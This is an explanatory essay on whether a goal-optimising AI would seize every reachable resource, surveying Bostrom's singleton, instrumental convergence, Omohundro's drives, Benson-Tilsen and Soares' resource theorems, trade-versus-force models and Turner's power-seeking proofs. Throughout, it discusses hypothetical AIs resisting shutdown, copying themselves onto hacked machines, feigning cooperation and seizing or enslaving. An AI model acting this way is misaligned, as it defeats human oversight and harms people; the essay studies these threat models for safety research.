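# Would a general optimising AI take control of everything it can reach?

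## What is a singleton, and what does the expansion claim say?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning, and people who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence use it for one possible outcome of AI development, in which one system or group has no rival able to check it. Some of them also make the expansion claim, which is that an AI pursuing almost any goal well enough would extend its control over every resource it can reach, including living things and people. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom laid out most of the reasoning behind this claim between 2007 and 2014, and philosophers have questioned it since.

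### Bostrom's definition

In set theory, a singleton is a set with one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, applied the word to a political order with a single agency at the top. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Whether an agency counts as a singleton depends on its domain. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach, while two singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

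The definition is broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) whose plans nobody could thwart. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no government. If every advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, those cultures and their shared values would together form an "agency" in his broad sense. On the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the test is whether humanity behaves roughly like a coherent agent.

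So a singleton need not be one mind. It could contain many agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could choose its goals. It also need not be harmful. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, and Bostrom counts this as the main reason to want a good one. The main reason to fear a bad one is that nothing outside it could correct it. Other states can overtake or invade a badly run state, and its people can emigrate, but a singleton has no rival states and leaves its people nowhere else to go. LessWrong's *Singleton* includes an even worse case, a singleton that destroys civilisation on coming to power.

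A singleton need not try to enlarge its powers. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that acts as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, guaranteeing security and perhaps little else, so that people would hardly notice it in daily life. Large human bureaucracies typically want to micro-manage and expand, but Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would. Bostrom also thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, but that forecast does not cover how far it would extend its control.

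### The vocabulary of the argument

*Substrate* means any physical medium that an agent can run on, act through or draw resources from. A data centre is the obvious example, but a factory, a forest or a person could also be one. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, a post on the EA Forum, uses the word more narrowly to mean the AI's own hardware, which wears out and needs upkeep.

An *optimiser* is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to achieve its goals. A route planner that compares thousands of roads and picks the fastest is a simple example. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines the term more strictly, requiring the system to search internally and explicitly represent its objective. The paper gives a bottle cap as a contrasting example. The cap holds water in very well because a person searched for a design that would,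 but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Training optimises a neural network, but the finished network may or may not do any searching of its own.

A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. For someone saving for a house, the house is the final goal and the money is an instrumental goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives deliberately odd examples of final goals an AI might have, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible.

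A *utility function* puts final goals into numbers. In the version that Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses, a function u gives each possible outcome o a number between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility:

EU = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes that option. Suppose a household robot's utility function gives 1 to coffee on the table, 0.5 to tea and 0 to nothing. A trip to the shop has a 70 per cent chance of producing coffee and a 30 per cent chance of producing nothing, so its expected utility is 0.7. Making tea is certain to work and has an expected utility of 0.5, so the robot goes to the shop. If the function gave tea 0.8 instead, an equally intelligent robot would stay in and make tea.

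The *orthogonality thesis* is the same observation on a larger scale. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. A superintelligence could, for instance, care only about calculating more decimals of pi. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people will build. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist.

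According to the reconstruction in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that a paperclip disaster needs only skill at reaching goals, whereas a superintelligence would by definition also be able to reason about goals and ethics, which would be enough to avert the disaster. The last step is weak because an agent can follow an ethical argument without being moved by it. Bostrom had already allowed for a superb planner that lacks whatever faculty makes moral facts motivating. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a more practical objection. It argues that an intelligence flexible enough to deal with people, other AIs and the weather cannot have one rigid goal that settles every decision, and that adaptable minds need several values in balance. Even if that is right, it probably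 bears more on what developers could get to work than on what is conceivable.

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share many instrumental ones, such as surviving and acquiring resources. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns, which people with all sorts of aims file because not filing brings trouble that would interfere with those aims.

The last term is *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all rivals together. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly, as having an effective counter to every move an opponent could make. The advantage is relative to the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

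Having such a lead is also different from using it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog post, takes the early Cold War as the nearest historical parallel. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war. The idea never went beyond a strategy exercise. Bostrom separates the advantage from the willingness to use it, while the blog post combines them because a weapon an actor would never use can hardly count as decisive. Separating them is better for the expansion claim, because the disagreement is about what an AI would want to do with a lead.

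### Ruling and expanding

Whether one agent rules and whether anyone expands are independent questions, so there are four possible worlds.

| | Expansion | No expansion |
|---|---|---|
| **A singleton** | A superintelligence without rivals spreads its infrastructure outwards from its home planet | A barely noticeable enforcer keeps the peace and takes little for itself |
| **Several rivals** | Competing powers race to colonise space and burn up its resources | Competing powers deter each other's bids for dominance |

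Three of the four come from Bostrom's papers. The 2012 paper describes the expanding singleton, and the 2005 note describes the quiet enforcer and the colonisation race, the latter taken from a model by the economist Robin Hanson. The fourth comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argue for deterrence, nonproliferation and containment on the Cold War pattern. As an example of the alternative, they describe an American crash programme to build superintelligence in a desert compound. They expect that satellites would easily spot it and that China would respond while it was still running.

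The full expansion claim belongs in the top left cell, but much of the evidence people offer for it fits other cells equally well. An argument that AIs would want resources supports the whole left-hand column, and an argument that one AI would pull ahead of the rest supports the whole top row. The difference between the two left-hand cells may not matter much to anyone living on land that an AI could use.

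### What an AI can control, and what it might do with living things

The claim is trivially false unless "everything it can reach" has a limit. A thing is controllable for an agent if the agent could take some course of action that would let it decide what happens to that thing. What an agent can control depends on its position as well as its intelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the extent of an AI's possible actions its *affordances*, and treats these as a separate ingredient of agency alongside intelligence and goal-directedness. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) applies the idea to present-day software agents. Failed tools, invalid actions and limited memory determine which sequences of actions an agent can complete, so its best reachable plan may be far from the best possible plan.

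But an AI's reach can grow. An agent with a web browser and a budget can rent a server and use it to do things it could not do before. The expansion claim therefore covers everything an AI could eventually control by using what it controls first. Physics sets the outer limit, since Bostrom notes that the accelerating expansion of the universe will put remote regions permanently out of reach.

Control also leaves open whether an AI would use what it controls, replace it or leave it alone. Suppose an AI controls a valley full of bees. If it needs the crops there pollinated, it could keep and manage the bees, or clear them out and fly small drones instead. If it has no interest in the crops, it could leave the valley alone. People face the same three possibilities. An AI could pay, persuade or coerce them into working for it. It could replace them. *The three main doctrines on the future of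 AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes one feared route on which people gradually cede control as AI systems take over economic, political and social functions. Replacement could also be physical, if the AI wants the matter or the space. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that humans might be threats to such an agent and that they "certainly constitute physical resources." That is true, but it doesn't settle which of the three an AI would choose. The choice depends on the resources each option would take and on whether the AI's goals give any weight to the bees or to us.

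### The claim in six steps

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of Bostrom's 2014 book, includes the premise that an early superintelligence could "bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control". That concerns ability alone. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* likewise treats gaining a decisive advantage and going on to capture the accessible universe as different premises. Spelled out in full, the expansion claim needs six things to hold:

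1. The AI wants more. Whatever its final goal, extra resources and control would help, and it acts on that.
2. It wants everything. The reasons for taking more do not run out at some modest level, and nothing else it values outweighs them.
3. Developers build AIs of this kind, with goals of this sort and a habit of optimising for them.
4. It has the means to take control of machines, land, organisms and people.
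5. One system wins, instead of several holding each other in check.
6. The winner stays whole, and does not split into factions or drift into copies with different aims.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that many writers treat as one: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. As an example, Thorstad says that money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but rejects robbing a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. The example shows that the third claim does not follow from the first. It is weaker evidence that the third is false, because the restraint comes from values that a capable AI might not have if orthogonality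 holds.

Six steps can be unlikely to all hold even when each one is likely. If each had, for illustration, an 80 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all six holding would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe from power-seeking AI has the same form, with each premise conditional on the ones before. Multiplying the chances can also understate the danger, because a failed step does not always mean a safe world. If the fifth step fails, several AIs might still take everything between them.

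### Two meanings of "default"

People who accept the claim often say that expansion happens "by default". J. Dmitri Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* quotes Bostrom's 2014 statement that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. "Default" has two meanings in this literature.

In one sense, a default is what will probably happen unless somebody deliberately prevents it. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, describes the drives of advanced AI as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* says that human designers would have to counteract them. In another sense, which Tarsney uses, a default is what agents with most *possible* final goals would do. To make this exact, Tarsney imagines drawing a utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks whether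 an agent with that function would be more likely than not to pursue the thing in question.

A type of goal can be common among all possible goals but rare among the AIs that developers build, or the reverse. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but hardly any published books are, because writers do not pick letters at random. Developers do not pick goals at random either, so a goal that is very rare among all possible goals could still turn up in most AIs if ordinary commercial training happened to produce it.

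Even if most possible goals share a tendency, it therefore takes an extra premise to show that the tendency is a real danger. Tarsney offers the premise that developers would find it hard to be very confident, before releasing a new agent, that training had removed the tendency. Tarsney does not fully endorse this premise, and says it is currently unclear whether reliably removing such tendencies will be hard.

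## Why would an AI take resources from places it does not care about?

Resources from one place can be useful in another. An AI that cares only about its factory might still drain the lake next door for cooling water. Omohundro and Bostrom made this argument in words, and two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, later turned it into a mathematical model.

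### Omohundro's drives

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot cannot play if somebody switches it off, so it would try to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, so it would break into other machines and copy itself onto them. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid theft. Omohundro compares the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

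In his original paper, Omohundro argues that a system with a goal does better if it improves its own software and hardware, since each improvement helps it for the rest of its existence. To do this safely, it has to understand itself and be clear about its goals, because a careless change could leave a future version working against them. It therefore expresses its goals as a utility function and chooses roughly like the rational agents of economics. Omohundro concludes that it will then protect itself and its utility function, acquire resources and try to use them efficiently.

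The argument that an AI would have a utility function relies on the harm caused by inconsistent preferences. In the talk, Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel without ending up anywhere better. Other agents could exploit such a weakness, so a self-improving AI would have a reason to remove it first. Bostrom is less impressed by a related argument about inconsistent beliefs, because an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by keeping a few such beliefs. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical review of Omohundro's paper, treats the utility function as a key assumption. It adds that people are partly evidence against the drives, since many reject high-powered careers and some do not want to improve themselves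 in Omohundro's sense.

An agent will probably try to acquire resources if it notices that more would help and nothing holds it back. Omohundro lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and having more of them helps with almost any goal. Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that an agent also has reason to get resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others out. If somebody else already has them, the agent could get them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. An agent whose goal mentions only chess has no reason to prefer trade unless trade uses fewer resources. Omohundro proposes building AIs with cooperative goals and creating laws and enforcement for them, much as human societies do to restrain sociopaths.

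### Bostrom's version

Bostrom's 2012 paper lists five instrumental goals: survival, keeping final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. He infers from their usefulness that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would have many uses for extra resources, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. The AI could run itself faster and for longer, create new lives or whole civilisations, or build backups and defences. These projects could easily use up more than one planet. People often pile up wealth to gain status, friends or mates, so a superintelligence with no society to impress might be content with enough computing power to run its own mind. Bostrom rejects this objection because the AI could still use resources for these other projects.

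Collecting resources would also become easier. Once an AI could build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from the material it finds, one successful launch would be enough to start colonising much of the observable universe. Even resources of very little value would then be worth collecting. Bostrom argues that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, because it could use those resources to work out better uses for the planet and to strengthen its defences.

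It might seem that an impatient AI would stop at some point, since distant gains would count for so little. Bostrom replies that distant costs would count for equally little. Suppose the AI discounts the future at a rate r, and that a probe launched in year t costs C and brings in resources worth B after a delay of d years. The value of that launch today is

e^(−rt) × (B × e^(−rd) − C)

The first factor shrinks as t grows, but it never changes the sign of the result, so if a launch is worthwhile now, the same launch is worthwhile in a hundred million years.

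Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition applies to a superintelligent singleton with mature technology. An agent without efficient ways to collect and use resources may use more of them in expanding than it gains, and if it starts late, rivals may already have taken everything within reach. Bostrom also says that uncertainty about other powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways that nobody fully understands.

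### A universe made of regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) states the argument precisely enough to prove parts of it. Its model universe has a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides a pool of resources among the regions and chooses an action for each one. The actions available in a region depend on the resources allocated there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones, and whatever remains goes back into the pool.

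Technology counts as a resource in this model because having it, as with a smelter, makes new actions possible. The model can also represent space travel, by giving the agent's actions no effect in a distant region until it has acquired the resources to get there.

The agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here s₁ is the final state of region 1, and so on. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if that region's term is the same whatever state the region ends up in. The agent picks a plan with the highest total among those it could carry out. Regions affect one another only through the shared pool, so the agent can have no reason to act in a region it is indifferent to, except to get resources from it.

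A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that returns everything it uses and also produces something new. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make but later return it. Their formal definition is stricter than this example suggests, because every action has to return what it used. Solar panels that take a year to return the energy used to make them would qualify only if one time step in the model lasted at least a year.

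### Three theorems

Suppose an agent cares about a factory and is indifferent to a meadow.

Theorem 1 applies when the meadow has a cheap lunch that uses only resources the agent's best plan leaves idle. At least one optimal plan then takes resources from the meadow. If an optimal plan takes nothing from the meadow, the agent can add the cheap lunch to it. The factory loses nothing, because the lunch uses only idle resources and returns them, and the change in the meadow does not affect the agent's utility. The new plan is therefore also optimal. This is a weak result, since the agent could just as well choose the original plan and leave the meadow alone.

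Theorem 2 gives a condition under which every optimal plan takes resources from the meadow. Let u be the best result the agent can get in the factory without anything from the meadow, and let v be a result it can get in the factory with resources from a cheap lunch in the meadow. The condition is that v is greater than u. A plan that takes nothing from the meadow can score no higher than u, so it cannot be optimal.

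Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about the meadow a little. Let Δ be the largest difference that the meadow's state could make to the agent's utility. Every optimal plan still takes resources from the meadow if

v > u + Δ

Even if the agent changed the meadow from the best possible state to the worst, it would lose at most Δ there and gain more than Δ in the factory.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the mathematics is not difficult, and that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are still useful because they show what the conclusion depends on. But they are weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that rational agents will "tend to seize all available resources". Theorems 2 and 3 guarantee only that the agent takes at least one action that produces resources. An agent that took a single bucket of water from a lake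 could satisfy them. Thorstad points to this gap between pursuing some power and pursuing enough to disempower humanity.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example called the Bit Universe to extend the argument from taking some resources to taking nearly all of them. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. The agent can *burn* a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's 1s multiplied by a weight for that region.

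In a simple example, a factory starts as 000 with a weight of 1, a meadow starts as 101, and the agent starts with no energy. If the agent stays out of the meadow, it can burn one of the factory's 0s and use the energy to flip another, for a utility of 1. If it is indifferent to the meadow, it can burn all three bits there and use the energy to turn the factory into 111, for a utility of 3. Burning a bit is a free lunch, so Theorem 2 applies, with u = 1 and v = 3.

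The best plan changes as the meadow's weight goes up:

| Weight on the meadow | Meadow at the end | Factory at the end | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXX | 111 | 3 |
| 0.1 | XXX | 111 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 1X1 | 11X | 3.2 |
| 2 | 111 | 1XX | 7 |

A weight of 0.1 doesn't change the agent's choice here, because sparing the meadow's two 1s would add only 0.2 to its utility but leave the factory with one fewer 1. The agent would spare them only if the weight were above 0.5. A smaller weight can make a difference when the factory needs less energy. If the factory started as 110, it would need only one unit, and an indifferent agent could burn any of the meadow's bits to get it. An agent with a weight of 0.1 would burn the 0 and keep both 1s.

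Suppose that people live in the meadow and like it as 101. None of the four outcomes in the table leaves it that way. With a weight of 2, the agent takes nothing from the meadow, but it spends energy there to turn the people's 0 into a 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent gives a region any positive weight, at most one 0 will remain there at the end. They conclude that a region is safe only if the agent cares about it in something like the way its inhabitants do.

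That conclusion depends partly on the choice of utility function. An agent in the Bit Universe always gains utility from more 1s, so it never has a reason to preserve what it finds. One could easily write a different function that gives the meadow a utility of 5 if it stays at 101 and 0 otherwise, and an agent with that function would leave the meadow alone. Writing such a function for the real world would be much harder, because human preferences are complicated and a function that captured only some of them could go wrong in the same way as the Bit Universe one.

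### Is the Earth worth stripping?

The theorems apply to the Earth only if its resources are worth more than the resources used to extract them, a condition included in *New paper*, MIRI's summary of the work. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this condition is easy to meet. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on an average square metre contain around another 10⁸ joules of chemical energy.

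On these figures, the living matter holds only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. An AI seeking energy would get far more over time by covering the ground with solar panels than by burning what grows there. People and animals would be in more danger of losing their land than of being burned as fuel.

A common objection is that there is vastly more energy elsewhere. The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that space may be a better place to collect sunlight and cool computers, but reply that an AI could use both space and the Earth. To show that it would leave the Earth alone, one would have to show that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yielded. They find this hard to believe, since people with far less ability already get a surplus from the biosphere.

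In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a structure of collectors that captures nearly all its light. If the AI left a gap so that sunlight could reach the Earth, it would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that energy. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, and argues that Arnault would still say no.

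The comparison shows that even a small gift needs a motive, but also that a very weak motive might be enough. In the terms of Theorem 3, the Earth's sunlight is worth so little to such an AI that even a tiny Δ could outweigh it. If the AI's utility rose in proportion to its income, it would spare that sunlight as long as it valued a living Earth at more than about half a billionth of everything else it had. As in the Bit Universe, though, it would have to value the Earth as people want it to be, and not just as a place to put more of what the AI likes.

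### What the model assumes

The agent in the model has no real rivals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the model can handle other agents only if the main agent has some way to predict the effects of its actions in the regions where those agents live. Real rivals could inflict heavy losses on an agent that tried to seize resources. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with one deterrent. An agent could change its own goals so that it valued revenge, even when revenge left it worse off, and then show the change to anyone thinking of attacking it.

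An AI that delegates work to other AIs might also create rivals. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the economist Joshua Gans's argument that a paperclip maximiser might hold back from seizing everything because it might be unable to control the AIs it would need for the work. Thompson sets this possibility aside and assumes an AI strong enough to control them.

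Adding up utility region by region also means the agent cannot value a relationship between two regions, such as a fair division of water between them. The total depends only on the regions' final states, so it makes no direct difference whether the agent bought its resources or stole them, although many human objections to theft concern that difference. The model has no simple way to represent an agent that would rather have less than steal, except by treating a record of the theft as part of some region's final state.

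The clean division into regions is also unrealistic, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, because the physical world has no such boundaries. The model therefore probably understates the danger to neighbouring regions, since a real factory could poison a meadow without taking anything from it.

The model also assumes that resources are never harmful to have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows when this is true. If an agent gains new options while its old ones stay available and keep their value, the best result it could achieve cannot get worse. It may not get better either, and the agent may fail to use the new options well. But acquiring resources in the real world can take time, change the surroundings and provoke a response. An AI that seized a power station might gain electricity but lose the trust of everyone who supplied it with chips. The power station would then not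 have been a "cheap lunch" in the model's terms. The theorems are still true in such a case, but we can no longer use them to predict what the AI would do.

Finally, the agent can search through every feasible plan and knows what each would lead to. Ten possible actions at each of fifty steps would give 10⁵⁰ sequences to consider. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that no real system can do this. They argue that a powerful system that approximates this maximising would probably strip a region of its resources too, but only if it could work out how. We cannot use the model to predict when a system with limited abilities would be able to do so. The model also places the agent outside its own universe, where nothing can damage it, so it represents self-preservation only awkwardly.

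All of this concerns an agent whose utility function is already fixed. Other work, such as Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, starts from desires drawn at random and examines which choices they favour.

### Would trade protect people?

An AI could buy what it wants instead of taking it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss two earlier writers, Hall and Waser, who expected powerful AIs to behave ethically because cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal. Much of this optimism relies on *comparative advantage*, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

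Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce either 100 kilograms of zinc or 100 chip designs, while a person can produce either 10 kilograms of zinc or one chip design. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one design for each kilogram of zinc it mines, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design. If they trade at half a design per kilogram, the AI gives up half as much for zinc as it would by mining it, and the person gets five times as many designs per hour of work as they could make themselves.

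Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than having no dealings at all, but not that it is better than taking. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's point that the principle did not guarantee that horses would stay out of glue factories once cars arrived, or that Europeans would get richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans than by taking their land. In the zinc example, the person needs land to live on and grow food. If the AI would gain more from using that land as a solar farm than from trading, and can take it easily, comparative advantage gives it no reason to hold back.

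Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model leads to the same conclusion. Their agent trades as long as trade brings in more resources than force would. They think it is reasonable to expect a machine to trade if it is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but not if it has a decisive strategic advantage.

Force can also fail. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) argues that the drives are less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but cannot be confident of it. The AI has to compare what it expects from cooperating with what it expects from attacking, given that it might lose. If it values cooperation at 60, victory at 100 and defeat at 0, it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. Better treatment from humans would raise that threshold, because cooperation would be worth more to the AI.

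Thompson asks what happens when an AI is too strong to lose and gives no weight to human welfare. If people can move their production to the territory of a rival AI, the local one has a reason to take less so that they stay. If they have nowhere to go, it may still do better by taxing them than by taking everything. Stealing all their zinc brings a large payoff S once, but afterwards people have little reason to produce more, and the AI gets only a small payoff s in each later period. Taxing brings a moderate payoff T every time. If δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the AI's patience, taxing is better when

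δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S at 100, T at 40 and s at 10, the AI taxes if δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because a digital system has no natural lifespan. On this view, the worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted. Thompson warns that some proposals to make AIs safer by giving them short-term goals could therefore backfire.

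The weak point is the assumption that T is larger than s, meaning that people's continuing output is worth more to the AI than whatever it could get after ruining them. If the AI could replace them with machines that brought in 50 in each later period, it would do better to take everything at once, however patient it was. A more patient AI would gain more from replacing them.

Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. An AI's computing power might be better used for interstellar engineering than for mining zinc, so it would leave the zinc to people. This is plausible while computing power and robots are scarce, but less so once the AI can build more of both, since mining zinc would then take some extra hardware and very little of its attention. People would also keep using land and sunlight that the machines could use.

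Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take from people. People could produce just enough to live on, leaving little to steal, and a moderately patient AI that wanted more zinc would then have to pay them in advance. If an AI needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, Thompson suggests people could pay it to do less damage. Both proposals work only if people have something the AI wants and cannot take more easily by force. Skilled work might meet that condition for a while, but land would not.

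Any protection from trade also lasts only as long as trade serves the AI's goals. Bostrom imagines an AI that calculates decimals of pi and cooperates with people because that helps it do so. If destroying humanity would ever produce more decimals, its behaviour would immediately take "a sinister turn". Its earlier cooperation would have given little warning, because its goals would not have changed.

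Even where Thompson's argument works, it gives the AI a reason to keep people alive and leave them part of what they produce, but not to leave them free of its control. Thompson accepts that enslavement fits the model, with the AI providing food, healthcare and education because healthy, educated people produce more.

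## Do most possible goals favour gaining power?

The simplest argument that *most* goals favour power relies on counting. Suppose an agent with randomly drawn goals must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one final state, and the right door to a choice of three others. If the draw isn't biased towards any state, each of the four is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the right door is better for three goals in four.

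Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the count with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to share out the utilities 10, 5 and 0:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
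| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four cases out of six. Staying alive is usually best because it leaves Pac-Man more outcomes to choose from. The argument doesn't assume that he enjoys being alive.

### Measuring power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems based on this kind of count. They model the world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. Each action moves the agent to a next state, which may depend partly on chance. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent gets at each step it spends there. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives the highest possible total of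 these discounted rewards on average.

Power, on their definition, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V(s) be the most discounted reward that the agent can collect starting from state s, and let R(s) be the reward for s itself. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, since it can no longer affect that. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step.

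In the paper's main example, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right, and it cannot undo its choice. The right room has two spots, and the agent can stay in either indefinitely. The left room also has two spots, but the agent has to leave one of them as soon as it arrives there. If each state's reward is a separate random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. The left room has a power of about 0.58 for a very patient agent, because if the better spot is the one it has to leave, it can be there only every other step.

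This measure counts options the agent has no idea how to use. Turner and colleagues point out that one of your possible policies is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. They offer a variant based on the best policy the agent knows about, under which an agent also gains power by learning.

### The two theorems

The figures of 1/2 and 2/3 depend on how we draw the rewards. If we knew that an agent valued only being shut down, shutdown would give it the most power. Turner and colleagues deal with this by comparing each reward function with its *permutations*, which give the same numbers to the states in a different order, as in the Pac-Man table. A statement holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever one we start from, at least as many permutations favour the statement as go against it, so "most" can include a tie.

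According to the first theorem, state A has at least as much power as state B for most reward functions if everything the agent could do from B has a copy, after relabelling, among the things it could do from A. The right room contains such a copy of the left room, because an agent in either room can stay in one spot or go back and forth.

According to the second theorem, if two actions lead to separate regions, and the first region contains a copy of the second, then the first action is optimal for most reward functions. To prove this, suppose a reward function makes the second region strictly better. Swapping that region's rewards with those of the matching states in the first region makes the first strictly better. Every function that favours the second region therefore has a partner that favours the first, so functions favouring the second can never be a majority.

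A related result suggests that agents that care only about their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. Such an agent will tend not to settle in any one state if it could settle in several others, and an agent that has been shut down cannot move to another state. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

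Turner and colleagues also show that if an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, the states' power differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent's power therefore depends most on choices it can't easily undo, such as being shut down or breaking a vase. They expect most goals to disfavour breaking the vase because it closes off options. An agent that wants to keep its options open thus has some reason to be careful about changes it can't reverse.

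Gaining power can also mean taking a longer route. In another example, one move leads to a position from which the agent can reach three resting places, and a second move leads to one from which it can reach only two of them. The first position has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But the second move is optimal with a probability of 2/3, because an agent whose favourite is one of those two places does better by going there directly.

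### Imperfect agents and trained agents

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli show that the count also works for non-optimal agents if they are *retargetable*. Suppose each goal setting that leads an agent to the ghost can be rearranged in n different ways that lead it to fruit instead, and no two settings share a rearranged version. Then at least n times as many settings lead to fruit as to the ghost. An agent that picks an outcome at random also tends to avoid the ghost, since two of the three outcomes are fruit. The result does not apply to an agent that goes to the ghost whatever its settings, because that agent is not retargetable.

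Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, because a useful method can produce systems for many different tasks. That seems plausible, but a developer who can easily retarget a system can also aim it at the rare goals that do not favour power.

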